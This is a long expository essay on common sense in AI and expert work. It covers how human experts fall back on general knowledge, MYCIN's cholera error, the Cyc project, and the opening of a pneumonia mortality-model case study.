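# Common sense in machine-learning systems: what happens when it is missing in expert work, and how systems can hand such cases over

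## What common sense is and how human experts fall back on it

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, common sense means the ability to use everyday knowledge to reach practical goals. Someone who moves a laptop out of the way before putting down a full glass is using common sense, and needs no training in electronics to do so. Computer scientists have wanted machines to have this ability since the 1950s, but for decades their successes were mostly programs with expertise, such as those that played chess or advised on infections.

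Specialists are trained for the cases their field usually meets, but eventually they face one that their training doesn't cover. They then fall back on common sense, their general knowledge of the world. A machine with only specialist knowledge can't do this, and may treat the case as ordinary. Some researchers try to give machines the missing common sense, while others try to build machines that detect unusual cases and pass them to a person, which they call deferral.

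### Three accounts of common sense

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave an early definition of common sense in 1958. *AI with Common Sense* (Bauer, 2024) quotes his definition, under which a program has common sense if it draws, unprompted, "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" from what it already knows and anything people tell it. For example, if a clerk tells the program that a patient is six years old, it should infer that an adult probably brought the patient in. Each inference like this is short, but there are a great many of them, and McCarthy's definition doesn't specify how many a program must make.

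Douglas Lenat led Cyc, a long attempt to write everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) describe common sense as the knowledge that encyclopedia writers assume their readers already have, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because nobody looks them up. A programmer who interviews a specialist is unlikely to hear them either, because the specialist also takes them for granted.

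In *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, Brachman and Levesque (2021) think that decades of work on everyday knowledge left out the most important part of common sense, which is the ability to make good use of that knowledge, gained from experience, to get ordinary things done. A person can know many everyday facts and still lack this ability. Brachman and Levesque compare merely knowing such facts to doing well in a trivia game, where the host asks whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear. When people tell someone to use a little common sense, they want that person to apply background knowledge in time to change what he or she does next.

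A system can fail because it lacks an everyday fact, or because it stores the fact but doesn't use it when it matters. The two failures can look the same from outside. Adding more facts fixes only the first. To tell which failure has occurred, someone has to ask the system for the fact directly and compare its answer with what it did.

The phrase has other meanings, and Bauer counts eight in all. They include Aristotle's capacity for joining the five senses into one perception, the moral feeling that holds a community together, and a circular definition of common sense as whatever AI tries to simulate. Bauer says most AI research treats common sense as a stock of shared knowledge. Brachman and Levesque's meaning is more useful for expert work, because a specialist who is stuck needs something to do next.

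### Routine, then common sense, then analysis

Brachman and Levesque also propose an order in which people deal with surprise. Much of what people do is routine and takes little thought. When something unusual interrupts the routine, they first use common sense, recalling a similar experience to quickly explain the event or choose a next move. If that yields nothing plausible, or the move fails, they turn to slower, more careful analysis. In an interview for TechTalks' *How to solve AI’s “common sense” problem*, Brachman adds that common sense lets people stop themselves when they are about to do something absurd. On this view, common sense is neither the fast, automatic thinking (System 1) nor the slow, effortful thinking (System 2) that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes. People use it to interrupt automatic thinking, usually without having to resort to effortful thinking.

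Suppose a radiologist spends the morning scanning abdomens with ultrasound. She finds the liver, gallbladder and kidneys in their usual places with little thought. In the ninth patient, she can't find the gallbladder. Her skill at reading gallbladder images is of little use here, so she does what any sensible person might do and checks whether a surgeon has removed it. She looks for a scar and asks the patient. Because a removed organ doesn't grow back, the answer usually settles the matter in seconds.

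But suppose this patient has no scar and has never had an operation. Now the examiner has to work out why she can't see the gallbladder. A gallbladder shrinks after a meal, so she asks whether the patient ate breakfast. It can sit in an unusual place, so she moves the probe. A few people are born without one, so she looks for older scans. She would not have time to do all this for every patient.

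Researchers have observed this switch in radiologists. For *The process of slowing down in clinical reasoning during ultrasound consultations*, they watched radiologists at outpatient appointments and identified the moments when near-automatic reading gave way to deliberate reasoning. Unplanned events triggered most of these moments: a remark by the patient, a surprising image, or the absence of something the radiologist expected to see. The researchers sorted the moments into four forms (shifting, checking, searching and focusing). The study distinguishes only automatic and analytical thought, so it supports the switch out of routine but gives less support to the separate middle step that Brachman and Levesque place between the two.

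Lenat and colleagues describe this fallback a little differently. As specific knowledge stops applying, people turn to increasingly general knowledge, but "reluctantly", because it is less powerful. As a last resort, they may draw an analogy from an unrelated field. A stymied doctor might think of the disease as an enemy in combat and ask what a commander would do, which could suggest containing the infection, or even giving it small chances in order to learn how it behaves. In both accounts, people turn to broader knowledge when specialised knowledge fails.

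Neither account is based on much measurement. Brachman and Levesque present their order as their own view, note that psychologists have written surprisingly little about common sense in adults, and say that earlier AI work never addressed when and how common sense is used.

### Brittleness and two ways to deal with it

Expert systems use hand-written rules to reproduce a specialist's judgement, but they have no common sense to fall back on. McCarthy (1984), in *SOME EXPERT SYSTEM NEED COMMON SENSE*, called them brittle, meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually don't detect their own limitations.

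Each of these defects suggests its own remedy. Developers can try to give a program the common sense it needs to handle cases beyond its scope. To keep it from exceeding its limits unnoticed, they can try to detect those limits and hand the case over. McCarthy wrote that MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections, did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations.

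Handing strange cases over to a person seems like the more modest project, because noticing that something is wrong takes less knowledge than fixing it. But it only helps if the person handles those cases better than the machine would have.

Brachman and Levesque argue that newer programs, built with machine learning, are as brittle as the expert systems were. Instead of writing rules, engineers set up a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions. A procedure called training then changes those values little by little until the function's outputs fit a large collection of examples, the training data. The result is called a trained model. For example, training on enough chest X-rays and radiologists' verdicts on them can produce a model that predicts the verdict on a new X-ray. A language model is a trained model for text. Its developers first train it to predict the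 next word, or piece of a word, across a vast body of writing, and then to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on models of this kind.

Good results on the training data are a reason to expect good results on similar cases. Researchers call a case out of distribution when it is unlike the training data. Examples are a child's X-ray, for a model trained only on adults' X-rays, and an image from a new make of scanner. These are a trained model's closest equivalent to cases outside an expert's routine. But a doctor may notice that a case is odd, whereas a model runs the same arithmetic on every input and produces an answer unless its developers have added some check. Brachman told TechTalks that systems without common sense make unpredictable and unexplainable mistakes when they reach the limits of their training.

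Even identifying those limits is harder with language models, because people have written about nearly everything. A question can use only familiar words and still describe a situation that hardly anyone has written about.

### How well experts cope with the unusual

All of this treats human experts as the standard and as the people who should receive difficult cases. There is decent evidence in their favour, but some evidence reflects rather badly on them.

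Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *'Slowing down When You Should'*, interviewed 28 surgeons from several specialties at four hospitals about the moments in an operation when they stop working automatically. The surgeons recognised the experience and connected it with good judgement. They had planned some of these moments, either because the operation always has a delicate step, such as tying the vessels at the top of the thyroid, or because the patient's scan showed something abnormal. Others were responses to surprises, such as finding a tumour stuck to the tissue around it. The surgeons also said that fatigue and confidence influenced whether they slowed down.

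In *Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room*, Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010) supplemented surgeons' own accounts by watching five surgeons of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts through 29 operations, 147 hours in all. They chose participants with a reputation for excellent judgement, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Their work therefore describes what good surgeons do when they slow down, but doesn't measure how often ordinary surgeons fail to slow down when they should. Interviews are poorly suited to measuring this, because surgeons can't report warning signs they never noticed.

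The psychologist Gary Klein found something similar among firefighters. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had an average of 23 years of experience, each about an unusual incident. Klein (1995) recalls in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* that the commanders insisted they never made decisions. They recognised a fire as a familiar type, so they knew what to expect and had an obvious course of action. When they had doubts, they imagined carrying out that one option and went ahead if it seemed workable. They made about 80 percent of their decisions in less than a minute. When a fire didn't behave as they expected, they looked for a new explanation that fitted what they were seeing.

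Fire Engineering's *TRAINING INCIDENT COMMANDERS FOR DECISION MAKING* retells a case from Klein's research in which a lieutenant ordered his crew out of a fire without knowing why. The crew had turned a hose on flames in the corner of a living room, then moved the hose and tried again, but neither attempt had any effect. The room had become much hotter and oddly quiet. A minute after the crew had regrouped outside, the floor collapsed.

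This is encouraging for anyone who wants machines to hand cases over, because the commander got the important decision right without a diagnosis. He only sensed that this fire wasn't behaving as fires usually do, and that sense came from years of fighting fires. An accountant in the same room would have had common sense but wouldn't have known that the quiet was strange. Klein's commanders are therefore good evidence that experts notice when a case doesn't fit the usual pattern, but weaker evidence that everyday knowledge helps them handle it.

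Klein also looked at 25 decisions that turned out badly. Inexperience was by far the most common cause, and late information caused fewer. In the remaining cases, the decision-maker had all the clues but explained them away one at a time.

Evidence for the last step, deliberate analysis, comes from chess. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) compared 20 grandmasters in slow games, with about three minutes per move, and in blitz games, with about seven and a half seconds. They used a chess program to measure how far each move fell short of the best one available. The average shortfall rose from 0.20 of a pawn per move in slow games to 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in blitz. If these players relied on recognition alone, having less time to think should have made little difference. Vidulich and Tsang also cite an earlier experiment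 in which strong players kept their first idea in 73 percent of easy positions but only 22 percent of difficult ones, so strong players seem to know, at least roughly, when a position needs more thought. Klein's model allows for deliberation, but Vidulich and Tsang think it overemphasizes intuition.

Klein later set out limits to expert intuition with Kahneman, who had long been sceptical of it. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agree that an intuitive judgement deserves trust only where the environment is predictable enough to learn from and the expert has had a proper chance to learn it. They add that an expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the expert is right. Experts have, more or less by definition, had little chance to learn cases outside the routine.

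Trafton Drew and colleagues hid a picture of a gorilla in a few slices of a lung scan and asked 24 radiologists to search the scan for nodules. Only four noticed the gorilla, as *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (Robson and Tangen, 2023) reports. None of the untrained participants noticed it, so expertise helped a little. Radiologists aren't expected to look for gorillas, but they can also miss medical abnormalities. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of such studies, reports that radiologists who have noticed one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others.

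Robson and Tangen found a case in which experts noticed less than novices. They gave 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices pairs of prints to match, and blended a gorilla into one print of the last pair. When the gorilla was small, both groups were about equally bad at noticing it. When it covered nearly the whole print, nine of 20 novices noticed it but only two of 20 analysts did, although the analysts had looked for about twice as long. The samples are small, and the difference disappears if one counts only people who mentioned the gorilla unprompted. The explanation is still believable, because the gorilla looked like thick ridges or too much ink, which analysts learn to look past. The analysts were also much better at matching, getting 93 percent right compared with the novices' 69 percent.

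Chess players show the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar cue brings a habitual solution to mind and that solution blocks a better one. The American psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with imaginary water jugs. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) gives an example in which the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the task is to measure out 100. The solver fills the 127-unit jug, pours off 21, then pours off 3 twice. After five problems that could be solved by the same method, over 80 percent of people kept using it when a shorter one was available. On a further problem that only the shorter method could solve, 64 percent failed, compared with 5 percent of people who had skipped the practice problems.

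Solving five puzzles does not make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet ran the experiment with club chess players in *Inflexibility of Experts*. They showed strong players a position with two ways to win and asked for the shortest, with no time limit. One was the smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every trained player knows, and the other was a less familiar three-move win. Players who missed the three-move win then saw the same position with one piece moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version. A separate group of 12 experts, who had seen both solutions, guessed how many players at each level would find the three-move win.

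| Players | Experts' guess | Found the short win with the familiar one available | Found it with the familiar one removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 86% | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 74% | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 59% | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | – | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | – | 13% |
| Class C (average) | – | – | 0% |

The familiar idea lowered the experts' performance to that of players about three standard deviations weaker, whom they would normally beat every time. The groups were small (18 percent of the masters means two people), but the pattern recurred with other positions and when players were simply told to find the best move. All the grandmasters saw the smothered mate first, like everyone else, but then found the shorter win within seconds. More expertise made players less rigid, which counts against the popular idea that experts know too much to think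 freely.

The players who failed said that they had kept searching for something shorter, and they seem to have believed it. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked the eyes of another group of candidate masters on the same position. The players' eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate the whole time they thought they were looking for alternatives. This casts doubt on experts' own accounts of how they check their work. The 12 experts' guesses suggest that even people who know the field well badly underestimate the effect.

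Experts can drop a familiar solution when its result is bad enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave players positions in which the familiar move was either good but not the best, or a blunder. When it was a blunder, every expert avoided it and gradually looked at it less. The lieutenant had a similar warning, because the water plainly wasn't working. A chess player who has found a sound mate in five has no such warning, and a doctor whose usual diagnosis fits most of the symptoms may not have one either. Nobody would think to ask a colleague in those cases.

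## MYCIN and Cyc: programs without common sense, and the attempt to write it down

MYCIN was an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues wrote it at Stanford University in the 1970s, first for blood infections and later also for meningitis. It gave good advice within those limits, but it had no common sense. Its developers described it in enough detail that a reader can trace one of its foolish answers to the parts of the program that produced it.

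### How MYCIN reached its advice

MYCIN asked the doctor a series of questions, which the doctor answered with single words or stock phrases, so the program never had to understand ordinary English. Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* reproduces a consultation about a 55-year-old man. The laboratory has grown bacteria from his blood but has not yet identified them. MYCIN asks how the bacteria respond to a standard dye, what shape they are, whether the man has burns and whether he has a fever. After dozens of questions, it lists four likely bacteria and recommends gentamicin, a single drug that covers all four, at a dose calculated from his weight.

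MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of production rules, which are if-then statements. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of the dye test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is "suggestive evidence" that it is *Bacteroides*.

The program worked backwards through these rules, as Shortliffe explains in *Details of the Consultation System*. It always began with the same goal rule: if the patient has an organism that needs treatment, list the drugs that may work against it and choose the best. To find out whether an organism needed treatment, MYCIN looked up the rules that could establish this, then the rules that could establish their conditions, and so on. When no rule could supply a fact, it prompted the doctor for it. It requested most laboratory results straight away, since the doctor might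 already know them. A doctor who wanted to know the reason for a question could type WHY, and MYCIN would display the rule it was trying to apply.

Medical evidence is seldom conclusive, so every fact and nearly every rule in MYCIN carried a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). One rule assigned an organism to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*, if it was gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. The expert who supplied the rule gave it a certainty of 0.8. In Shortliffe's example, the certainty was 1.0 that the organism was gram-negative, 0.8 that it was rod-shaped and 0.6 that it was aerobic. MYCIN took the lowest of these values, 0.6, and multiplied it by the rule's own 0.8 to give the conclusion a certainty of 0.48. If the certainty of any condition had been 0.2 or less, MYCIN would not have applied the rule.

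Suppose a second rule supports the same conclusion with a certainty of 0.5. MYCIN combined two positive certainty factors, X and Y, with the formula X + Y(1 − X). The combined certainty here is 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.52 = 0.74, so the second rule adds half of the difference between 0.48 and 1.

Conflicting evidence was harder to handle. MYCIN originally totaled the evidence for and against a conclusion separately, then subtracted one from the other. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, gives an example in which eight or nine rules support a conclusion with a combined certainty of 0.999 and a single rule opposes it with 0.8. The difference was 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2, so the one opposing rule could cancel the support of all the others. From about 1977, MYCIN divided this difference by 1 minus the smaller of the two values. In the example, 0.199 divided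 by 0.2 is more than 0.99. With more evenly matched evidence, such as 0.55 for and 0.5 against, the result is only 0.1.

Certainty factors were practical, but their theoretical basis was weak. Thirty rules with a certainty of 0.1 each would combine to give 0.96, even if they all rested on much the same evidence. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. MYCIN's developers knew of several such problems but kept the method because the program's advice was good.

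The factors also mixed likelihood with danger. *Pseudomonas* often kills and resists most common antibiotics, so the experts gave it extra weight in the rule for burn patients to make sure MYCIN would consider it. They could represent the danger to the program only by raising this number.

### Cholera and measles

McCarthy reported that MYCIN, when told that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. He wrote that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely be dead long before the two weeks were up. Cholera kills by dehydration, sometimes within hours, so the patient urgently needs fluids.

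McCarthy used the case to show that MYCIN had no information about its own limitations. He also listed what the program could represent, and the list suggests why it went wrong. It includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. He added that even patients were not really included. That slightly overstates it, because Shortliffe describes a patient record, with entries such as age and allergies, and rules that apply to it. But each consultation had only one patient, and MYCIN never compared patients.

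The goal rule made the omission worse. Under it, MYCIN looked for drugs that work against the organism, and tetracycline does. No rule in the chain below it could check whether the patient would live long enough to finish the course. The weight on *Pseudomonas* didn't help, because it affected only which bacteria MYCIN tried to cover.

A programmer could have added a rule to MYCIN about fluids for cholera, but this would have corrected its advice only for cholera. The program still could not have worked out that a treatment is useless if the patient dies before it takes effect. A doctor applies that fact to every disease, including ones not covered in medical school.

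MYCIN had a crude check for unfamiliar input. If a user entered a bacterium that wasn't on its list, it replied "unrecognized response", which was unhelpful but safe. The bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease would have produced this reply, since doctors came to understand the disease only after the program was finished. The cholera case didn't trigger it because MYCIN recognised every word of the case and had no way to detect an unfamiliar situation described in familiar terms.

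Van Melle calls one of MYCIN's features "commonsense". Before asking a question, the program checked whether the answer already followed with certainty from the facts it had, which spared doctors some silly questions. This was a small version of what McCarthy had asked for in 1958, but it covered only the facts MYCIN could represent.

McCarthy didn't think the cholera answer made MYCIN useless. A doctor using it would presumably have the common sense it lacked, and so would know that the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. Used as intended, MYCIN scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and as well as specialists when they worked in the same way.

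Experts disagreed about whether doctors could be trusted with that role. McCarthy asked some of them whether it would be appropriate to sell MYCIN on cassette to doctors with home computers. Some said yes, if someone kept it up to date. Others thought it was far from ready because it couldn't detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that this opinion came partly from programmers' habit of thinking their users are idiots.

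A doctor would easily notice the omission in the cholera case, however, since every doctor knows that cholera causes severe diarrhoea. Doctors consult a program like MYCIN when they are unsure about an infection, and they are then less likely to notice a subtler omission. MYCIN's explanations wouldn't have helped much either, because the WHY command displayed only the rules that the program was using, and no rule contained the consideration that was missing in the cholera case.

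Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, imagined a program for diagnosing skin diseases that is given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body. The program might diagnose measles. It would have rules about spots but none about what sorts of things can fall ill, because no dermatologist would think to mention that cars don't catch diseases.

### Lenat's remedy

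Douglas Lenat thought that such programs needed more knowledge, and that cleverer reasoning methods would not help much without it. The best evidence came from Dendral, an earlier Stanford program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, basic geometry allowed 42,867,912 possible structures. The number fell with each body of chemical knowledge the developers added, until only one structure remained. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that many useful specialist tasks need only 50 to 1,000 rules for competent performance.

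But they also saw that such a program performs well within its specialty but fails abruptly outside it. People are competent over a wider range, and their performance declines more gradually beyond it, because they can fall back on weaker, more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit can apply general knowledge of electronics, then experience with the manufacturer's other products. If those fail, the engineer can look for a "leak", as if electricity were water, turn the device off and on, or hit it.

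From this they drew the breadth hypothesis, which says that intelligent performance often depends on falling back on general knowledge and analogy in the way Lenat's team had described in 1985. They called it a hypothesis because they had less evidence for it than for the value of specialist knowledge.

Cyc, which Lenat started in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas, was his attempt to supply this breadth. His team stored knowledge in frames, which are records with named slots. The first encyclopedia article they encoded was three sentences about coke, the fuel. The frame for coke had slots for its colour (grey), its ingredients (mostly carbon) and the process that produces it. Most of the values in these slots were names of other frames, so the team also had to describe heating and smelting.

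They then moved each fact to the most general frame for which it was true. Nearly everything they had written about irrigation was true of transporting things in general, so the irrigation frame kept only details such as pipes, ditches and pumps. Afterwards they could add rain quickly, because rain also transports water.

Finally, Lenat and colleagues wrote down what the article's writer had expected readers to know, such as that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that people run an industrial process because its products are worth more than its materials. They were surprised by how much of this knowledge concerned economics and human motives. They also considered two sentences suggested by McCarthy, one saying that Napoleon died on St. Helena and the next that Wellington was saddened. A reader infers that Wellington was still alive and had heard the news. To explain that inference,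 the team had to record that people spread news about the famous, and then why they do.

Their best illustration of how Cyc would use such knowledge is a rule from a medical program. If a doctor asks a patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, the program concludes that the patient has X. The rule looks sensible to us because we know what doctors, patients and questions are. An ordinary expert system treats these terms as arbitrary labels and would run just as well if they were called F083 and F002. It would therefore accept a patient's answer about anything, including matters people lie about. Its programmers would discover the exceptions one at a time, by tracing wrong diagnoses back to the rule.

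Cyc would instead ask the expert to say what kind of thing an interview question is. The expert would place it under querying, which Cyc already has as a kind of two-way communication. The frames for communicating and remembering list conditions for success: the listener must understand the message, the speaker must want to convey it, and memories must be accurate. To find out how an interview can go wrong, Cyc gathers these conditions and negates each of them. The result is six exceptions that no medical expert had to enter:

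- The patient didn't understand the question.
- The doctor didn't want to ask the true question.
- The doctor misunderstood the reply.
- The patient didn't want to give the true answer.
- The patient misremembered the answer.
- The doctor misremembered what the answer meant.

Other general knowledge could then rule some of these out. For example, a doctor is unlikely to ask a misleading question on purpose, because doctors provide a service to patients.

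This is a concrete way to fall back on common sense, but whether it works depends on when the program does it. Lenat and colleagues proposed that Cyc could look for exceptions either when an expert first enters a rule or later, when the expert system gets stuck. Waiting doesn't help if the program can't detect its own errors. MYCIN never got stuck on the cholera case, because its answer satisfied all its rules. Looking for exceptions in advance avoids this problem, but Lenat and colleagues admitted that a deeper search would always find more exceptions, though less and less likely ones.

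The second part of the breadth hypothesis, analogy, was meant to work by matching frames. In the "medicine as warfare" example, Cyc pairs bacteria with enemy soldiers, infection with invasion and drugs with weapons. It then looks for anything found in only one of the two domains. If Cyc has a military rule about using infiltrators to undermine the enemy from within, but no medical counterpart, it could suggest one and make most of the substitutions itself, leaving a person to judge the result.

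Matching also produces nonsense. Lenat and colleagues pointed out that juries and doughnuts both come in twelves, but little follows from this. They also warned that an analogy can be powerful in one situation and disastrously misleading in a nearly identical one, citing the idea that nuclear weapons are like conventional weapons. Cyc would therefore need knowledge about when to trust an analogy. They accepted that their approach to analogy might not work on a large scale.

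The Cyc team planned to start by encoding about 400 articles of very different types from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. By the time these were done, it expected to have about 10,000 frames, half of them for common-sense concepts. From 1988 to 1993, between 10 and 50 less specialised workers would add the other 30,000 or so articles, mostly by copying and editing similar entries, such as the entry for pewter when adding another alloy. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years. Commercial products would follow in the mid to late 1990s.

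The plan included a test of whether common sense has a manageable size. In the autumn of 1985, each new article required dozens of new common-sense frames. Lenat and colleagues predicted that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten articles. If the rate didn't fall, they wrote, they would have to look for other ways of organising the knowledge. They were confident that AI researchers already understood enough to begin, and that nobody had yet done the work.

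### What came of Cyc

Ten years later, Lenat (1995) gave examples from about a million such assertions. You have to be awake to eat. You can't remember events that haven't happened yet. If you cut a lump of peanut butter in half, each half is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. He observed that saying such things aloud would probably confuse or insult the listener.

Commercial use came later than planned. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a new company, Lucid, selling applications of Cyc. It had worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask for patients who had bacteria after a certain heart procedure, and the program was meant to show the reasoning behind each selection. This was a sensible use of Cyc's logic, but it was very different from helping a medical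 program handle a case outside its scope.

Yuxi Liu concludes in the essay *Cyc* that the project failed. By Liu's count, it took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million over 40 years to produce 30 million assertions, or roughly $7 per assertion. The 150 person-years in the 1985 plan covered only entering the encyclopedia, so the two labour figures aren't strictly comparable, but the project clearly became far larger than its founders had expected.

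Lenat hoped that hand-written knowledge would only be a start. He predicted that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading and by running its own experiments, as Tsai (2025) quotes in *Obituary for Cyc*. The idea was reasonable, because a reader who knows more can learn more from a text. But Liu found that the breakthrough never came, though Lenat repeatedly predicted it was close.

Outsiders had little chance to test Cyc. Its owners restricted access to the full collection, and OpenCyc, the free version, contained only a small fraction of it, according to *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025). Liu adds that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, and that most publications about it described how knowledge was added rather than useful results. We therefore can't say how often Cyc would have avoided a mistake like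 MYCIN's, or how much of common sense it still lacked after 30 million assertions. Still, the absence of any public demonstration after four decades of funding counts against it.

Progress elsewhere is perhaps stronger evidence. In 1995 Lenat asked how far a user would get with a simpler system than Cyc, one without everyday common sense, and said that experience would settle the question. Chaudhri and colleagues think it remains unsettled. But they also say that much of the progress on tasks Cyc was supposed to help with, including translation, speech recognition and searching for information, came from neural networks, automated agents and simpler databases of facts. Evidently people could make progress on these tasks without first writing down common sense. Still, a program can translate most sentences well and be unable to handle a strange medical case, so this is better evidence about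 Cyc's market than about the breadth hypothesis.

### Whether common sense can be written down

Brachman and Levesque object that storing everyday facts is not the same as using them. Lenat's team had seen part of this problem. They stored methods of reasoning alongside facts, and said that an encyclopedia on a disk would be nearly worthless because a program couldn't find and apply what it needed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)*, recalls that Lenat at first seemed to regard the search for correct inferences as the main problem. Yet in the interview example, somebody has already asked Cyc how the rule might fail. Brachman and Levesque are interested in what makes a person ask that question at the right moment, and Cyc's published design offers much less there.

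The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more radical objection, which Peter Denning and John Arquilla retell in *The Context Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus argued that experts don't act by following rules, and that often no rule describes what they do. Even when they can state their rules, they can't state how they tell whether a rule is relevant to a given case. A second rule saying when the first one applies would need a third rule saying when the second applies, and so on. Denning and Arquilla connect this with a "background of obviousness", things so obvious to people that they have never put them into words.

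Lenat and Feigenbaum, who supported writing knowledge by hand, answered that knowing which strategy to use is just more knowledge, which programmers can write down like the rest. MYCIN already had a modest example, with rules that reordered or discarded other rules before the program tried them. Lenat and colleagues also found that explaining one common-sense fact by another did not lead to an endless regress, because the explanations soon reached basic facts about physics, economics and human motives.

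That finding answers only half of Dreyfus's objection. It suggests that explanations of a given fact come to an end, but not that a program can pick out the relevant facts in a new situation. For the cholera patient, Cyc might have needed to combine the length of the treatment, the speed of the disease and the fact that dead people don't recover. Each of these is easy to write down, but it is hard to get a program to combine them when it has a good antibiotic to recommend and 30 million other assertions to consider.

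Denning and Arquilla also go too far when they say that no expert system reached the level of human experts. By McCarthy's account, MYCIN reached that level, as long as the specialists worked the same way it did. But a specialist who works from MYCIN's questions can't glance at the patient and notice something the questions leave out, so the comparison removed much of the context that Dreyfus thought experts depend on.

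A related argument concerns tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people have but can't explain. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) repeats the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. On this view, expert systems captured only the shallowest and most regular part of expertise, and large language models (LLMs) do better because they store knowledge in their adjustable values without anyone having to state it. This explains well why nobody could write rules for recognising a face, but it explains the cholera and measles examples less well, because the knowledge missing there fits into one short sentence. In those cases, the trouble was that nobody thought to state it and that there are countless other sentences like it.

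Some tacit knowledge may also be easier to express than experts believe. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes using language models to find patterns in experts' decisions and turn them into written steps for novices. If this works widely, an expert's inability to explain a skill doesn't mean that it can't be put into words. But because the method learns from past decisions, it should be better at describing experts' routine than at anticipating the cases where that routine fails.

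Chaudhri and colleagues still want a large public collection of codified knowledge. Their paper has 32 authors and grew out of a 2025 workshop with more than 50 researchers. They argue that written knowledge is better than learning from examples when the rules are readily available, or when a task must be done accurately and in a way people can inspect. Their example of calculating income tax is a good one, since the rules already exist and errors have consequences. Their claim that people easily beat chatbots at arithmetic is out of date.

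Their most relevant argument is that language models contain enormous amounts of knowledge, but it has been difficult to guarantee how and when they will use it. A person can read an entry in a written collection, check its source and correct it, which isn't possible with a fact spread across billions of adjustable values. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) adds that explicit knowledge can pass from one system to its successors, although it concedes that Cyc was expensive and remained incomplete.

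The new proposal is meant to avoid several of Cyc's mistakes. It would be open to everyone, and many groups would contribute separate modules that engineers could install as easily as other software. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and, because most useful generalisations have exceptions, the circumstances in which it applies. Contributors could test a module by checking whether it improves performance on actual tasks, which outsiders could hardly do with Cyc.

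This is still a plan, with openly acknowledged gaps. A bottle contains wine and wine contains alcohol, but existing theories offer no general way to use context to tell these two senses of "contains" apart. Knowledge written in one formal language is also hard to move into another. Recording the circumstances in which a rule applies brings back Dreyfus's question, since a program must still recognise that it is in those circumstances.

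In expert work, written knowledge is probably most useful for checking another system's answer. A short list of requirements, such as "the patient must survive until the treatment works", could catch the cholera mistake without covering all of common sense. The check runs on every case, so it doesn't have to detect which cases are strange. But someone has to think of each requirement beforehand, and the experts hadn't thought to guard against the mistakes in this section.

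## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh and elsewhere trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, which suggested that patients with asthma could safely stay at home. Any doctor would see the danger, because asthma already makes it hard to breathe. The model had learned this rule from accurate hospital records, unlike MYCIN, whose rules came from experts.

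### The project and its data

Pneumonia put over 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, at a cost of more than $3 billion. Many might have recovered at home, more cheaply and comfortably. The researchers wanted a model to help doctors decide whom to admit and whom to send home with antibiotics.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals, about 11 percent of whom had died. Each record had 46 variables, including age, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The simplest method was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that gives each variable a weight and adds up the results. The most opaque was a neural network with about 600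 adjustable values.

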